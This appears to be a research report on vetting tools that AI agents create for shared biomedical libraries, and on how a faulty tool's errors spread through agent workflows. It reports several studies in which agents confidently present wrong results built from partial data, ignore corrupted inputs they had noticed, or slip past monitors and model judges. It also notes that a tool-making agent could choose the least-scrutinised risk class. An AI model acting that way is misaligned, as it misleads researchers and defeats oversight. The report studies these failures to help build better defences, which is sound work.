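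A model's review can also change what a person looks at. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review as a starting point. Those who had one concentrated on the places it mentioned and found a larger number of minor issues than developers working unaided, but not of serious ones. Today's models would probably point to better places, but they could still narrow reviewers' attention. The audit agent in the experiment by Queen and colleagues answered people's questions as they worked, which may partly explain why it helped so much. A platform could get some of the benefits of both unaided and model-assisted review by showing reviewers the model's findings only after their own first pass.

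### More review for riskier tools

If reviewers can't spend 45 minutes on every tool, they can spend less on those that are easy to check and more on those that are hard. Suppose the 100 tools consist of 60 database lookups, 30 statistical calculations and 10 trained models. Spending ten minutes on each lookup, 45 on each calculation and two hours on each model would take 52.5 hours instead of 75.

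Results from Yang and colleagues support this approach for model reviewers. An agent's odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the change itself as when finding it required outside knowledge, and they fell as changes grew larger. On code from two large company projects, where fewer bugs were visible in the change, detection was up to 25.5% lower. Yang and colleagues recommend matching both automated and human effort to the complexity of the change. A platform could do this by assigning human reviewers to tools whose correctness depends on something outside the code.

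The weakness is deciding which tools are risky. The nine-base tool is short, simple and draws on a trusted source, so almost any scheme, including ToolUniverse's sorting by origin, would put it in the ten-minute group. Ten minutes is enough to enter the positions of one start codon and check whether the tool returns ATG, but probably not enough to read the code and look up the routine's convention. Light review is therefore much safer when the reviewer uses the time to run a reference case.

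The risk class should also depend on what callers will do with the output. A lookup that feeds a decision about a patient's variant should get more review time than one that fills in a column of background information. The agent that made the tool shouldn't choose the class, since it could pick the one that gets the least scrutiny.

Relying on reviewers' instincts may not work either. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, maintainers approved AI-assisted changes from people with little stake in the code faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true for changes written without AI.

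### Sampling after admission

A platform can also admit tools on automated checks alone and have people review a random sample afterwards. Reviewing ten of the 100 tools takes 7.5 hours. The platform can use the sample to estimate what share of all admitted tools are faulty, including those with faults that the automated checks weren't looking for.

Reviewing a random sample is a weak way to find individual faulty tools. If five of the 100 tools are faulty, a sample of ten has a 58% chance of containing none of them. The estimate of the fault rate improves over time. After 13 weeks the platform would have reviewed 130 tools, and if the true rate were 5%, the estimate would usually fall between about 1% and 9%. Meanwhile, callers would have been using the faulty tools.

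A small sample can also look more reassuring than it should. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of agents that keeps a statistical summary of research on human-AI collaboration up to date. Its developers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step of the process, which they call a sanity check and not a formal study. That is fair, because 30 cases can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%, as with the 30 AlphaGenome questions. They also had a model from a different developer repeat the agents' decisions, and it agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to screen in. Agreement between models is easy to measure, but it is little help in finding mistakes that both make.

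Sampling also depends on reviewers recognising faults. A platform can measure this by occasionally placing a tool with a known fault, such as the nine-base tool, in the review queue and withdrawing it before registration. The share of these tools that reviewers approve is an estimate of the share of real faulty tools they miss. The planted tools also give reviewers a reason to keep expecting faults, whereas the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one.

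## Does vetting a library improve the agents that use it?

Most research on tool-making agents measures whether agents solve more problems with a library than without one, not how many of the library's tools are faulty. Many of the systems also vet tools with a task-success gate, which keeps a tool if an agent reaches the right answer with it.

### From Voyager to ToolLibGen

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saves a program to its skill library once a language model judges that the program achieved its goal. CRAFT, from the same year, checks programs against known answers instead. According to *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, GPT-4 writes a program for one training problem, and CRAFT discards the program if its answer is wrong. GPT-4 then rewrites the remaining programs as general functions, and CRAFT discards any that don't run.

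*ToolLibGen* (2025) presents a more elaborate pipeline that builds libraries from worked answers to questions in science, mathematics and medicine. GPT-5 writes the tools, and GPT-4.1, the solver, tries them out.

1. GPT-5 turns the worked answer to a question into one or more Python functions.
2. The solver tries the original question with each function. GPT-5 passes the function if it helped the solver reach the correct answer, and otherwise rewrites it, for at most three rounds.
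3. GPT-5 sorts the functions by topic.
4. A coding agent merges the functions on each topic into a smaller set.
5. A reviewing agent has the solver answer the original questions with the merged set and requests changes where it fails, again for at most three rounds.

The medical library began with 100,000 questions, which yielded 142,000 functions and, after merging, 5,800.

In the published algorithm, the second step does not keep failed functions out of the collection, because the algorithm adds a function when the loop ends, whether it passed or ran out of rounds. If the actual code does the same, the check determines only how much rewriting a function gets.

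The reviewing agent is supposed to make sure that merging loses nothing, but it tests only whether the solver can still answer the original questions. In one printed example, the coding agent merges several functions into a general tool for Bayes' theorem. One of the originals, written for a question about whether twin boys were identical, worked out which blood-group genes a couple's children could inherit. The merged code contains nothing about blood groups, but it could still pass review because the solver can supply the genetics itself.

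### Four ways to admit a tool

*Joint Optimization* compares CRAFT with two other tool-making systems, KTCE and TroVE, and with its own system, SMITH. All four ran on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The scores are average percentage accuracy on reasoning puzzles. The new tasks are ones SMITH had not trained on.

| System | How a tool gets in | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | | 58.0 | 55.7 |
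| TroVE | The solution that defines it beats one that reuses old tools and one that uses none | 52.6 | 55.9 |
| KTCE | It wins a majority vote among similar candidates | 61.0 | 65.1 |
| CRAFT | It comes from a program that answered its problem correctly, and it runs | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| SMITH | It answers at least one of 16 held-out questions | 85.2 | 79.9 |

A majority vote measures agreement, so if three of five candidate sequence tools drop the first base, the vote selects a faulty one. TroVE also removes tools that agents rarely use. After 500 problems, it keeps only tools used at least three times, but a frequently used tool can still be wrong.

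SMITH uses the acceptance test as a training reward. The model sees four easy questions with answers and writes a tool. A copy of the model, which sees only the tool's schema, then tries 16 harder questions. Part of the reward is the share it answers correctly through a successful tool call. This resembles a shared library more closely than the other designs, because the copy can't see the tool's code and the model that wrote the tool can't see the test answers.

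But the bar for entering SMITH's pool of tools is very low. A tool that gives the right answer only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of getting at least one of 16 questions right (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Such a low bar may be fine for a pool that supplies training exercises and evicts its worst tools when full, but in a shared library it would admit tools that are nearly always wrong.

The ranking in the table doesn't show how much the gates contributed, because the systems also write, store and retrieve tools differently. The scores are also sensitive to small errors in grading. When the researchers fixed bugs in their grading of the rival systems, TroVE's score on new tasks rose from 40.6 to 55.9 and KTCE's from 48.7 to 65.1. Both increases are larger than the gap between KTCE and CRAFT.

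### Experiments that remove the check

An ablation is a better test of what a check contributes because it removes one part of a system and keeps everything else. ToolLibGen reports one on 300 science questions, with Qwen3-8B as the solver. Qwen3-8B answered more questions correctly with tools that had gone through rounds of testing and rewriting than with tools written in a single pass.

However, the researchers scored each tool on the same question that had guided its revision. GPT-5 also had the correct answer while rewriting, so the gain is weak evidence of how the tools would do on new questions.

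The SMITH ablations use new questions. One removes the judge, a language model that reads each tool's code and schema and scores their quality. Another apparently reduces the held-out questions from 16 to one.

| Version of SMITH | Training tasks | New tasks | Questions about large tables | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 86.6 | 78.3 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| No judge | 82.6 | 67.8 | 18.3 | 42.6 |
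| One held-out question | 78.6 | 73.9 | 46.8 | 32.3 |

Removing the judge lowered scores on new tasks by more than ten points. The effect of using fewer held-out questions is less clear, since accuracy fell on three measures and rose on the fourth. Scores for the full system also varied by two or three points between repeated evaluations. These are the most useful ablations of the group, but they changed how a model learned to write tools and did not test how agents performed when the gate was removed from a finished library.

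An earlier version of SMITH shows a risk of adding several checks into one score. Some tools had a schema that named a function missing from the code, so nobody could call them. The structural check gave these tools zero, but the judge's rules only halved their score. In a single training step, the share of tools failing the structural check rose from 2.6% to 23.9%, which the researchers attribute partly to this mismatch. They recommend that a fatal fault score zero in every check. A registry should do the same, because tidy code doesn't make up for a tool that doesn't work.

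### A right answer beside a wrong tool

A higher benchmark score shows that a library helped on those tasks, but not that each tool is correct. In the KTCE results in *Joint Optimization*, the tool KTCE had produced for about half the tasks only returned an empty string. The agent still scored 96.7% on syllogisms and 96.2% on greatest common divisors, because the model could work out the answers without a tool. On several other tasks, KTCE scored 100% without calling a model, because its code fell back on solvers that people had written. KTCE scored zero on base conversion, which needed a working tool, although failed calls to the model contributed to that.

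A gate that checks only the final answer becomes less reliable as the solver becomes more capable, because the solver can succeed without the tool. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 66.7% of ToolLibGen's hard medical questions with no tools, so a useless tool would pass such a gate on about two thirds of those questions at the first attempt. ToolLibGen reduces this risk by having GPT-5 assess whether the function helped, but that check still depends on one model's judgment of another's reasoning.

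A partly wrong tool is harder to notice than an empty one. ToolLibGen's blood-group function takes each parent's genes as letters and pairs every letter from the mother with every letter from the father. In its source question, the mother has blood group O and the father AB. Given "O" and "AB", the function correctly predicts that half the children will be AO and half BO.

Suppose a caller enters "A" and "B" for parents with those blood groups. The function returns AB for every child, but two such parents can have a child of group O if each carries a hidden O gene. The input names indicate that genotypes are expected, so a careful caller would enter "AO" and "BO", but the function accepts the single letters without a warning. Testing the function on its original question can't reveal this problem.

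The nine-base sequence tool would also do well under a task-success gate. Suppose the task is to say whether a 100-base interval contains GAATTC, the site that the enzyme EcoRI cuts. A single site could start at any of 95 positions, and an agent using the faulty tool would miss it only at the first, because the tool omits the first base. The agent would also rarely report a site when there was none.

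ToolLibGen examined 50 wrong answers to mathematics questions, and the most common cause was that the model had relied on its own reasoning and ignored what the tool offered. A task-success gate may therefore also reject a correct tool, or send it back for an unnecessary rewrite, because the model calling it made a mistake.

A platform can adapt the stub check that Pasternak and colleagues applied to tests by repeating each task with the tool replaced by one that returns nothing. If the agent does equally well, its success is not evidence that the tool works. KTCE's empty functions would have failed this comparison on every task. The blood-group function and the sequence tool would pass it, so the platform still needs to compare each tool's output with reference cases.

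### Skills written by people and by agents

The largest comparisons from 2026 concern agent skills, the kind of package that ClawHub distributes. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 87 tasks from eight fields, using automated tests to grade each result. With human-curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The pass rate rose most on the 14 natural science tasks, from 42.0% to 70.8%.

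On three combinations, the researchers also tested an agent that wrote its own skills and then solved the task with only those. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

| Agent | Curated skills | Skills the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

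These results are a warning for self-extending systems such as STELLA, but the gap between the columns does not measure the value of vetting. Li and colleagues traced the losses to three causes: the solver never found some of the skills, writing them took effort away from the task, and some contained confidently stated mistakes. A check for correctness would address only the mistakes. The experiment also had no condition in which somebody vetted the agents' skills before use, which is the comparison a registry would need.

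The gain from curated skills is probably somewhat inflated. The SkillsBench maintainers rejected candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference to the results, so the benchmark favours tasks where skills matter. Li and colleagues screened out skills that leaked task-specific answers, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the remaining skills are still tailored to their tasks. For example, one task is to identify which river stations flooded, and its three skills supply the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days.

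Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In the cases that Li and colleagues audited, a skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better default method or pointed the agent to software it couldn't debug. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points on average, while those with four or more gained 10.1. Library maintainers therefore have a reason to reject some correct tools, or at least to state when a simpler method will do.

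An earlier edition of SkillsBench found a much smaller loss from agent-written skills. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports an average loss of 1.3 points across seven combinations and calls for independent replication. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, and some shared tasks got new instructions or skills, so the two figures don't show that newer agents write worse skills.

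### Large libraries with little filtering

Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and tested how well agents performed when they had to search among them. They removed duplicates and skills with unsuitable licences or missing names and descriptions, but did not test whether the skills were correct. They then ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. The pass rates below are for Claude Opus 4.6.

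| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, which the agent must load | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, which the agent may load | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Search of the large pool, with curated skills included | 40.1% |
| Search of the large pool, without curated skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Much of the drop in performance came from adding irrelevant skills, even though the good ones were still available. In the last search condition, the agent loaded a skill in only 16% of runs. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower than they did with no skills. Vetting each skill for correctness would not have solved the problem of selecting the right one, although a smaller library might have made selection easier.

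An unfiltered pool can still be useful if the agent adapts what it finds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general set of computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 57.7% to 65.5% when it retrieved skills from the pool and refined them for each task. This suggests that some vetting can happen when an agent uses a skill. That is easier with instructions, which an agent can read and edit, than with a remote tool whose code it never sees.

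Liu and colleagues varied what was in the pool but not how it grew. ToolLibGen comes closer to measuring growth. As the number of source questions rose from 1,000 to 20,000, the chance of retrieving a relevant tool from the unmerged collection fell sharply, while retrieval from the merged library stayed accurate. The merged library also did better on new medical questions, where GPT-4.1 scored 59.1% with it, 54.6% with the unmerged collection and 55.8% with no tools. But the merged tools had gone through the reviewing agent too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of better vetting.

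None of these experiments used a biomedical library with many users. ToolLibGen's medical library comes closest, but its users were language models answering exam-style questions, and ToolLibGen did not compare vetted and unvetted copies of it. A platform such as ToolUniverse could run that comparison by keeping a separate test copy of its library that includes the rejected tools, then giving agents with each version the same research tasks. For each task, it would need to record whether the final answer was right and whether each tool the agent called returned the right output.

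## How does a faulty tool's error spread through the workflows that call it?

A faulty tool's wrong result often goes directly into another tool, and the agent that reports the conclusion may be several calls away from the fault. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can't show how the error spread through those calls.

### From a missing base to a wrong conclusion

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a DNA variant changes a protein. The gene's coding part starts at position 201, and the variant replaces the T at position 209 with a G. The agent uses the sequence tool to fetch positions 201 to 212, and a second tool to change the ninth letter to G. A third tool translates the original and the changed DNA into protein by reading codons, groups of three letters that each stand for one amino acid.

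| Step | With a correct sequence tool | With the faulty one |
|---|---|---|
| DNA returned | ATGGCTGTTTAC | TGGCTGTTTAC |
| Ninth letter | T (position 209) | T (position 210) |
| Original protein | methionine, alanine, valine, tyrosine | tryptophan, leucine, phenylalanine |
| Protein with the variant | methionine, alanine, valine, tyrosine | tryptophan, leucine, leucine |
| Conclusion | No change | Phenylalanine becomes leucine |

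The faulty tool drops the first of twelve DNA letters, so every codon starts one letter late. The translation tool ignores the last two letters because they don't form a codon. Every call succeeds because eleven letters are as valid an input as twelve. The agent then reports that a harmless variant alters the protein.

A stricter tool at any step could have stopped the run. If the translation tool rejected sequences whose length isn't a multiple of three, the length error would send the agent or the researcher back to the sequence. If the second tool checked the original letter before changing it, it would still miss the fault here, because positions 209 and 210 are both T. But neighbouring letters in random DNA match only about a quarter of the time, so the check would expose the fault for roughly three variants in four. The agent might also notice that the protein starts with tryptophan,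 when nearly all human proteins start with methionine. Stopping the run would take some of the researcher's time, but if it completes, they have no reason to doubt the answer.

Now suppose the agent records in the project's shared notes that the variant changes phenylalanine to leucine. A second agent, choosing variants for a laboratory test, reads the note and adds this one to its list. The note contains neither the DNA nor the name of the tool, so the second agent can't find the missing letter from it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in groups of agents, where unverified claims go into shared memory, other agents use them as premises, and repetition makes the claims look better supported.

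*From Spark to Fire* (2026), a study of how errors cascade between agents, counts a false claim as spread once another agent adopts it in its own work. It defines false consensus as adoption that passes a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds. How fast a group reaches that point depends partly on whose work each agent reads. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that highly connected agents redistribute reliable and unreliable information alike. A summary file that every agent on a project reads would presumably spread both too.

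Errors can also shrink as they pass from one tool to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses an amplification factor to measure how errors change along chains of agents. The factor is below 1 if the error fades, near 1 if it persists and above 1 if it grows. The effect of the missing base depends on the next tool. It hardly changes the share of G and C letters in a long interval, but it can change every amino acid in a translation.

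### An audit of tools that agents already call

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, September 2026) reports an audit of scientific databases and services that agents reach through ToolUniverse, such as ClinVar, which collects laboratories' reports on human genetic variants. The detailed part of the audit covered 15 of these resources, which have 104 ToolUniverse tools between them.

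A language model agent read each resource's documentation, release notes and reported bugs to find places where the resource's website, its API and the ToolUniverse wrapper might differ. An API (application programming interface) is the service that other programs, including the wrapper, use to query a resource. For each suspected failure, the researchers generated a question that depended on the missing or altered information, and a second agent answered it using ToolUniverse. They then repeated the test with four more questions if the first run had failed and two more if it had not. Two of the researchers checked the 198 test cases for the 15 resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

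| Where the failure arose | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| The resource's API | 52 |
| ToolUniverse's wrapper | 25 |
| The resource itself, or the agent's reading of the output | 11 |
| Undetermined | 3 |

One case concerned EMDB, a database of electron microscopy structures with more than 61,000 entries. A search through the tool returns at most 1,000 of them. If a broad search hits that limit and the agent presents the results as all the matching structures, it makes a false claim about the database. Singh and colleagues use the term "silent amplification" for this process, in which a limitation that is fairly harmless where it arises becomes a more serious error when an agent treats partial output as complete.

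In the ClinVar case, the wrapper was at fault. Laboratories submit separate reports on a variant, and only some of them count towards ClinVar's overall classification. ClinVar's website and API both show which ones count, but the wrapper leaves this information out. An agent weighing the reports could therefore include some that ClinVar doesn't count. Similarly, the wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, omits the measures of a genome's completeness and contamination, so an agent can't tell whether a genome is contaminated.

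The third kind of error can occur even when the tool works correctly. ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, gives each binding site a score of −10 × log₁₀(q), where q measures how easily the signal could have arisen by chance. A score of 500 therefore means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent in the audit read a valid score of 500 as a raw count.

The 52 API cases are the most difficult for acceptance testing. A reviewer who compares the ClinVar wrapper's output with the API's reply will find the missing field. But if the API itself leaves something out, a wrapper that copies the reply perfectly will pass that comparison, and the reviewer has to compare the output with the website instead. Better wrapper code would have prevented at most about a quarter of the confirmed failures, but better descriptions could have made many more of them visible. For example, the description "Returns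 at most 1,000 results" would have given the agent a reason not to claim that its list was complete.

The audit doesn't show how common such failures are. Singh and colleagues built each test around a failure they already suspected, so 91 of 198 (46%) is the share of those suspicions that proved right, and they warn against reading it as a typical rate. They also describe their choice of the 15 resources in two ways. In one passage they selected resources with documented candidate failures that they could investigate, and in another they chose the 15 at random. The first method would favour resources with known problems.

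The split between API and wrapper faults is also approximate. Singh and colleagues define a wrapper gap as something the API offers but the wrapper doesn't. One of their examples is a sequence-annotation service of KEGG, a database of biological pathways, but they state that KEGG's API doesn't offer it either. They also class the EMDB limit as a wrapper fault in one place and attribute it to the API in another.

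The audit doesn't record whether a person or an agent wrote each wrapper, so it can't show whether agent-created tools fail more often. It also found few errors like the nine-base fault. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). Only six occurrences involved data that were mismatched, incorrect or ambiguous. This may be because the audit compared documentation, which reveals missing fields but often misses wrong arithmetic.

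### Whether agents notice a wrong result

Error-injection experiments are a more controlled way to study how errors spread. The researcher replaces a tool's reply with a faulty one and records what the agent does next.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into tool results while six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool. Another type left the format intact but changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on e-commerce tasks drawn from real company workflows. Each model continued from the same record of earlier steps, which ended in a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error.

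Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, for 2,100 runs with a fault. They counted how often an agent confidently stated a wrong or unsupported result. In one example, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because a query had returned only half of the rows.

| Experiment | Measure | Explicit error | Silent fault |
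|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent identifies the anomaly and acts on it | 47–59% | 21–34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent completes the task correctly | 51–56% | 28–40% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent states a wrong or unsupported result | 15.3% (access denied) | 38.3% (partial data) |

The 58.8% overstates how well agents detect silent faults, because agents in Kraishan's study also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. If they raise false alarms at the same rate on corrupted results, they recognise only about 44% of the faults ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). In RITE, the models completed 72% to 83% of tasks when the value was correct, so a silent error roughly halved their success rate.

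In RITE, agents noticed wrong numbers most often and wrong categories least often. A wrong number can look odd by itself, but a wrong category looks odd only to an agent that considers the rest of the task. A biomedical example of a wrong category might be a lookup that returns "lung cancer" instead of a particular subtype. Some errors were harmless. When a video needed an average watch time above 60 seconds, for example, it made no difference whether the tool returned 64 or 77.

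Wrong values near the start of a workflow did the most damage. Agents noticed them more often than later ones but completed only 31% of those tasks, compared with 40% when the error came late, probably because an early error has more steps left to affect. The difference is uncertain because only 13 of the 167 test points were late, but it raises concern about lookup tools, which tend to come first.

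Agents that miss a fault rarely go back to look for it. Kaynar and colleagues found that when a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They call this silent ingestion, because the agent accepts the data on first contact and builds on it. They also varied only the content returned by the same faulty call. Agents stated wrong or unsupported results in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it reported that the data were unavailable.

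Calling the tool again helps only if the second reply is right. In RITE, a repeated call returned the correct value, and agents that noticed the error and repeated the call completed 66% of their tasks, compared with 39% for agents that noticed it but didn't repeat the call. The faulty sequence tool would drop the first letter every time, so repeating the call would not help.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Tao and Yin gave agents questions about small data tables and corrupted the tool's replies, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop, but left the tables intact. On 118 tasks, a GPT model in three agent frameworks had an accuracy of 92% to 99% with clean replies, and 26 to 39 percentage points lower with corrupted ones. If only the first reply was corrupt, a second attempt at the task helped a great deal. If later replies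 could be corrupt too, agents sometimes checked the answer, received more bad evidence and kept the wrong conclusion. A useful check on an agent-created tool therefore has to rely on something other than that tool.

### Instructions and monitors

Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. Kraishan tested one instruction on two models, asking the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected, and detection of silent faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Zhang and colleagues required a separate step in which the model considered whether to trust each result. Their three models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but success rose only modestly, and one model didn't improve at all. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced wrong or unsupported answers overall but not on partial data, where an agent that believes its data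 are complete doesn't think it is inventing anything.

More reasoning doesn't clearly help agents catch a tool's errors. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, the share of runs with wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they act, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the written reasoning was a few sentences about the last tool result, while the long deliberation may be mostly about the next action. Kraishan tested only three pairs of models, and one of the reasoning models had trouble formatting tool calls correctly.

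A monitor can catch some of what the agent misses. Kaynar and colleagues built one that combined a stronger language model with code that checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tools' outputs. It cut wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% of runs with partial data. The monitor started work after an error message, and partial data produced none, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The code would pass an answer computed from half the rows, because that answer matches the rows the tool returned. It would also approve "phenylalanine becomes leucine", since the translation tool returned those amino acids.

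Language model judges can underestimate how far errors spread. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one input to an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and compared each run with an unaltered run of the same task. Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where the altered call ran without an error, the agents got 186 of the 277 tasks they had otherwise answered correctly (67%) wrong. Three language models judging the same pairs by majority vote put the overall increase at only 2.5 percentage points. They compared the answers with task descriptions, and a description such as "weather analysis" doesn't show that the temperature belongs to another city. A library that monitors its tools with a language model judge would need to give the judge the correct values.

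Gurram tested mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and two of the seven rarely completed a tool call, so the exact figures won't apply to current agents. Some of Gurram's tools were medical, such as a drug-interaction checker, but all were simulated, and the other four experiments used no biomedical tools. The evidence closest to biomedical research comes from *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers corrupted the input files for ten bioinformatics tasks. The agent identified the corruption in seven tasks but continued the analysis anyway in three of those seven. In a task to find the variant behind a case of cystic fibrosis, it missed that the sample information was scrambled and produced incorrect results. The researchers ran each task only once with corrupted data, and some of the damaged files were unreadable, which makes the error obvious.

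### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose 3% of the tools in a library are silently wrong. In the earlier example, even the strictest test left 4% of accepted tools faulty. If a workflow calls n tools whose faults are independent, the probability that at least one is faulty is

1 − 0.97ⁿ.

For eight tools this is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%.

| Share of tools that are faulty | Workflow calls 3 tools | 8 tools | 20 tools |
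|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| 3% | 9% | 22% | 46% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 88% |

Calling a faulty tool doesn't always produce a wrong conclusion, because the fault may not affect that particular input or the error may shrink in later steps. If each faulty tool led to a wrong conclusion two times in three, roughly as in Gurram's runs, a workflow that makes eight tool calls would reach a wrong conclusion about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸).

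The calculation assumes that the tools' faults are unrelated, and many workflows probably use the same few tools. Suppose 100 workflows each call eight tools, and 3% of tools are faulty as before.

| Which tools the workflows call | Average number affected | What happens in a particular library |
|---|---|---|
| No tool in common | 22 | Usually between 14 and 30 workflows are affected |
| One in common, seven different | 22 | 97% chance of about 19, 3% chance of all 100 |
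| The same eight | 22 | 78% chance of none, 22% chance of all 100 |

Sharing tools doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes errors occur together. This undermines the common practice of checking a result by having several agents work on the same question. If they all call the same faulty sequence tool, they can agree on the wrong amino acid, and their agreement shows only that the tool is consistent. Faults can also cluster by maker, since an agent that misunderstood the coordinate rule may have written ten tools with the same error.

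Because a few tools get heavy use, maintainers can also lower the risk across many workflows by improving those tools. Suppose five of the eight tools in a typical workflow come from a set of 50 popular ones, and maintainers bring the fault rate among those 50 down to 0.5%. The chance of meeting a faulty tool then falls from 22% to 11% (1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.97³), even if the thousands of other tools stay at 3%. Maintainers therefore have good reason to review a tool again after admission if it receives many calls, whatever its initial risk class.

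When tools call other tools, a workflow depends on more tools than the caller sees. Suppose each of the eight tools calls two others. If these are all different, the workflow depends on 24 tools, and the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 52%. If all eight call the same two, the workflow depends on only ten tools and the chance is 26%, but a fault in either shared tool reaches every step.

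Shared components also weaken cross-checks within a single workflow. An agent might trust the translation tool's protein because it matches the output of a separate gene-annotation tool. But if both tools get their DNA from the faulty sequence tool, they can make the same mistake. The agent could discover the connection only if the library or the provenance record listed each tool's internal calls.

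### Five retractions from one program

Software faults spread through science in this way long before AI agents. In 2001, Geoffrey Chang and a colleague published the structure of MsbA, a protein that carries molecules across bacterial membranes. They used X-ray crystallography, which works out a molecule's shape from how its crystals scatter X-rays. Four more papers followed by 2005, two on MsbA from other bacteria and two on a different transporter, EmrE. In December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) published a retraction. Science's *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006) attributes the errors in all five papers to a homemade data-analysis program.

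Crystallographers measure certain X-ray signals in pairs and use the small differences within each pair to help work out a structure. The program swapped the members of each pair, which reversed the sign of the difference. According to the retraction, this gave the structures the wrong hand, like a left glove in place of a right one. The swap doesn't generally mirror a structure by itself, so the error probably led to the wrong models in a more complicated way. The program ran normally, and the next program in the analysis accepted its data.

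In an excerpt of the Science story reposted online as *Science關於Scripps撤論文的報導節錄*, Chang says he inherited the program from another laboratory. He was in much the same position as an agent that calls a tool from a shared library. He also used the same program for each new structure, so any agreement among the three MsbA structures was weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses would have been.

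Some biochemical results didn't fit the MsbA structure, and The Scientist's *Retracted structures* quotes a researcher who says their group "knew it was wrong but couldn't prove why". Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher provided the proof in 2006 with a paper in Nature on a related protein. After reading it, Chang quickly traced the fault to the program. Locher suspected that Chang would have caught the mistake himself if he had taken the time to get a sharper image of the first structure.

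Other papers had cited the five studies 729 times by the time of the retraction, according to The Scientist. Many of those citations were probably passing mentions that didn't depend on the structures. But a citation doesn't show whether the citing paper used the faulty result, so readers would have had to check each paper.

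## What happens when an admitted tool turns out to be wrong?

Chang traced the fault in his program five years after the first paper that relied on it. A library can shorten that delay by retesting its tools after admission, and it can keep records that show which results a faulty tool produced. Both are needed even when the acceptance test is excellent, because a tool that was correct when admitted can be wrong a month later.

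### How a correct tool becomes a wrong one

An admitted tool can start returning wrong results even if nobody changes it. The corrected sequence tool subtracts 1 from the start before it passes the positions to the BED routine. If the routine's developers release a new version that counts from 1 and includes both ends, the tool will still send 100 and 110 when a caller asks for bases 101 to 110, and the routine will return bases 100 to 110, which is eleven letters instead of ten.

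Outside databases also change, which can break the tools that depend on them. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.2*, a copy of the notes for a May 2026 release, lists about 250 tool fixes, eight of which repaired tools after an outside service changed its interface. ToolUniverse retired its tools for OxO, a service that matches terms between biomedical vocabularies, because the European Bioinformatics Institute had deprecated the service, according to the notes for a June release in NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.4*.

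A remote tool can change with even less warning, because the server's operator can swap in a retrained model under the same name, schema and description. Any accuracy score measured at admission then applies to the old model.

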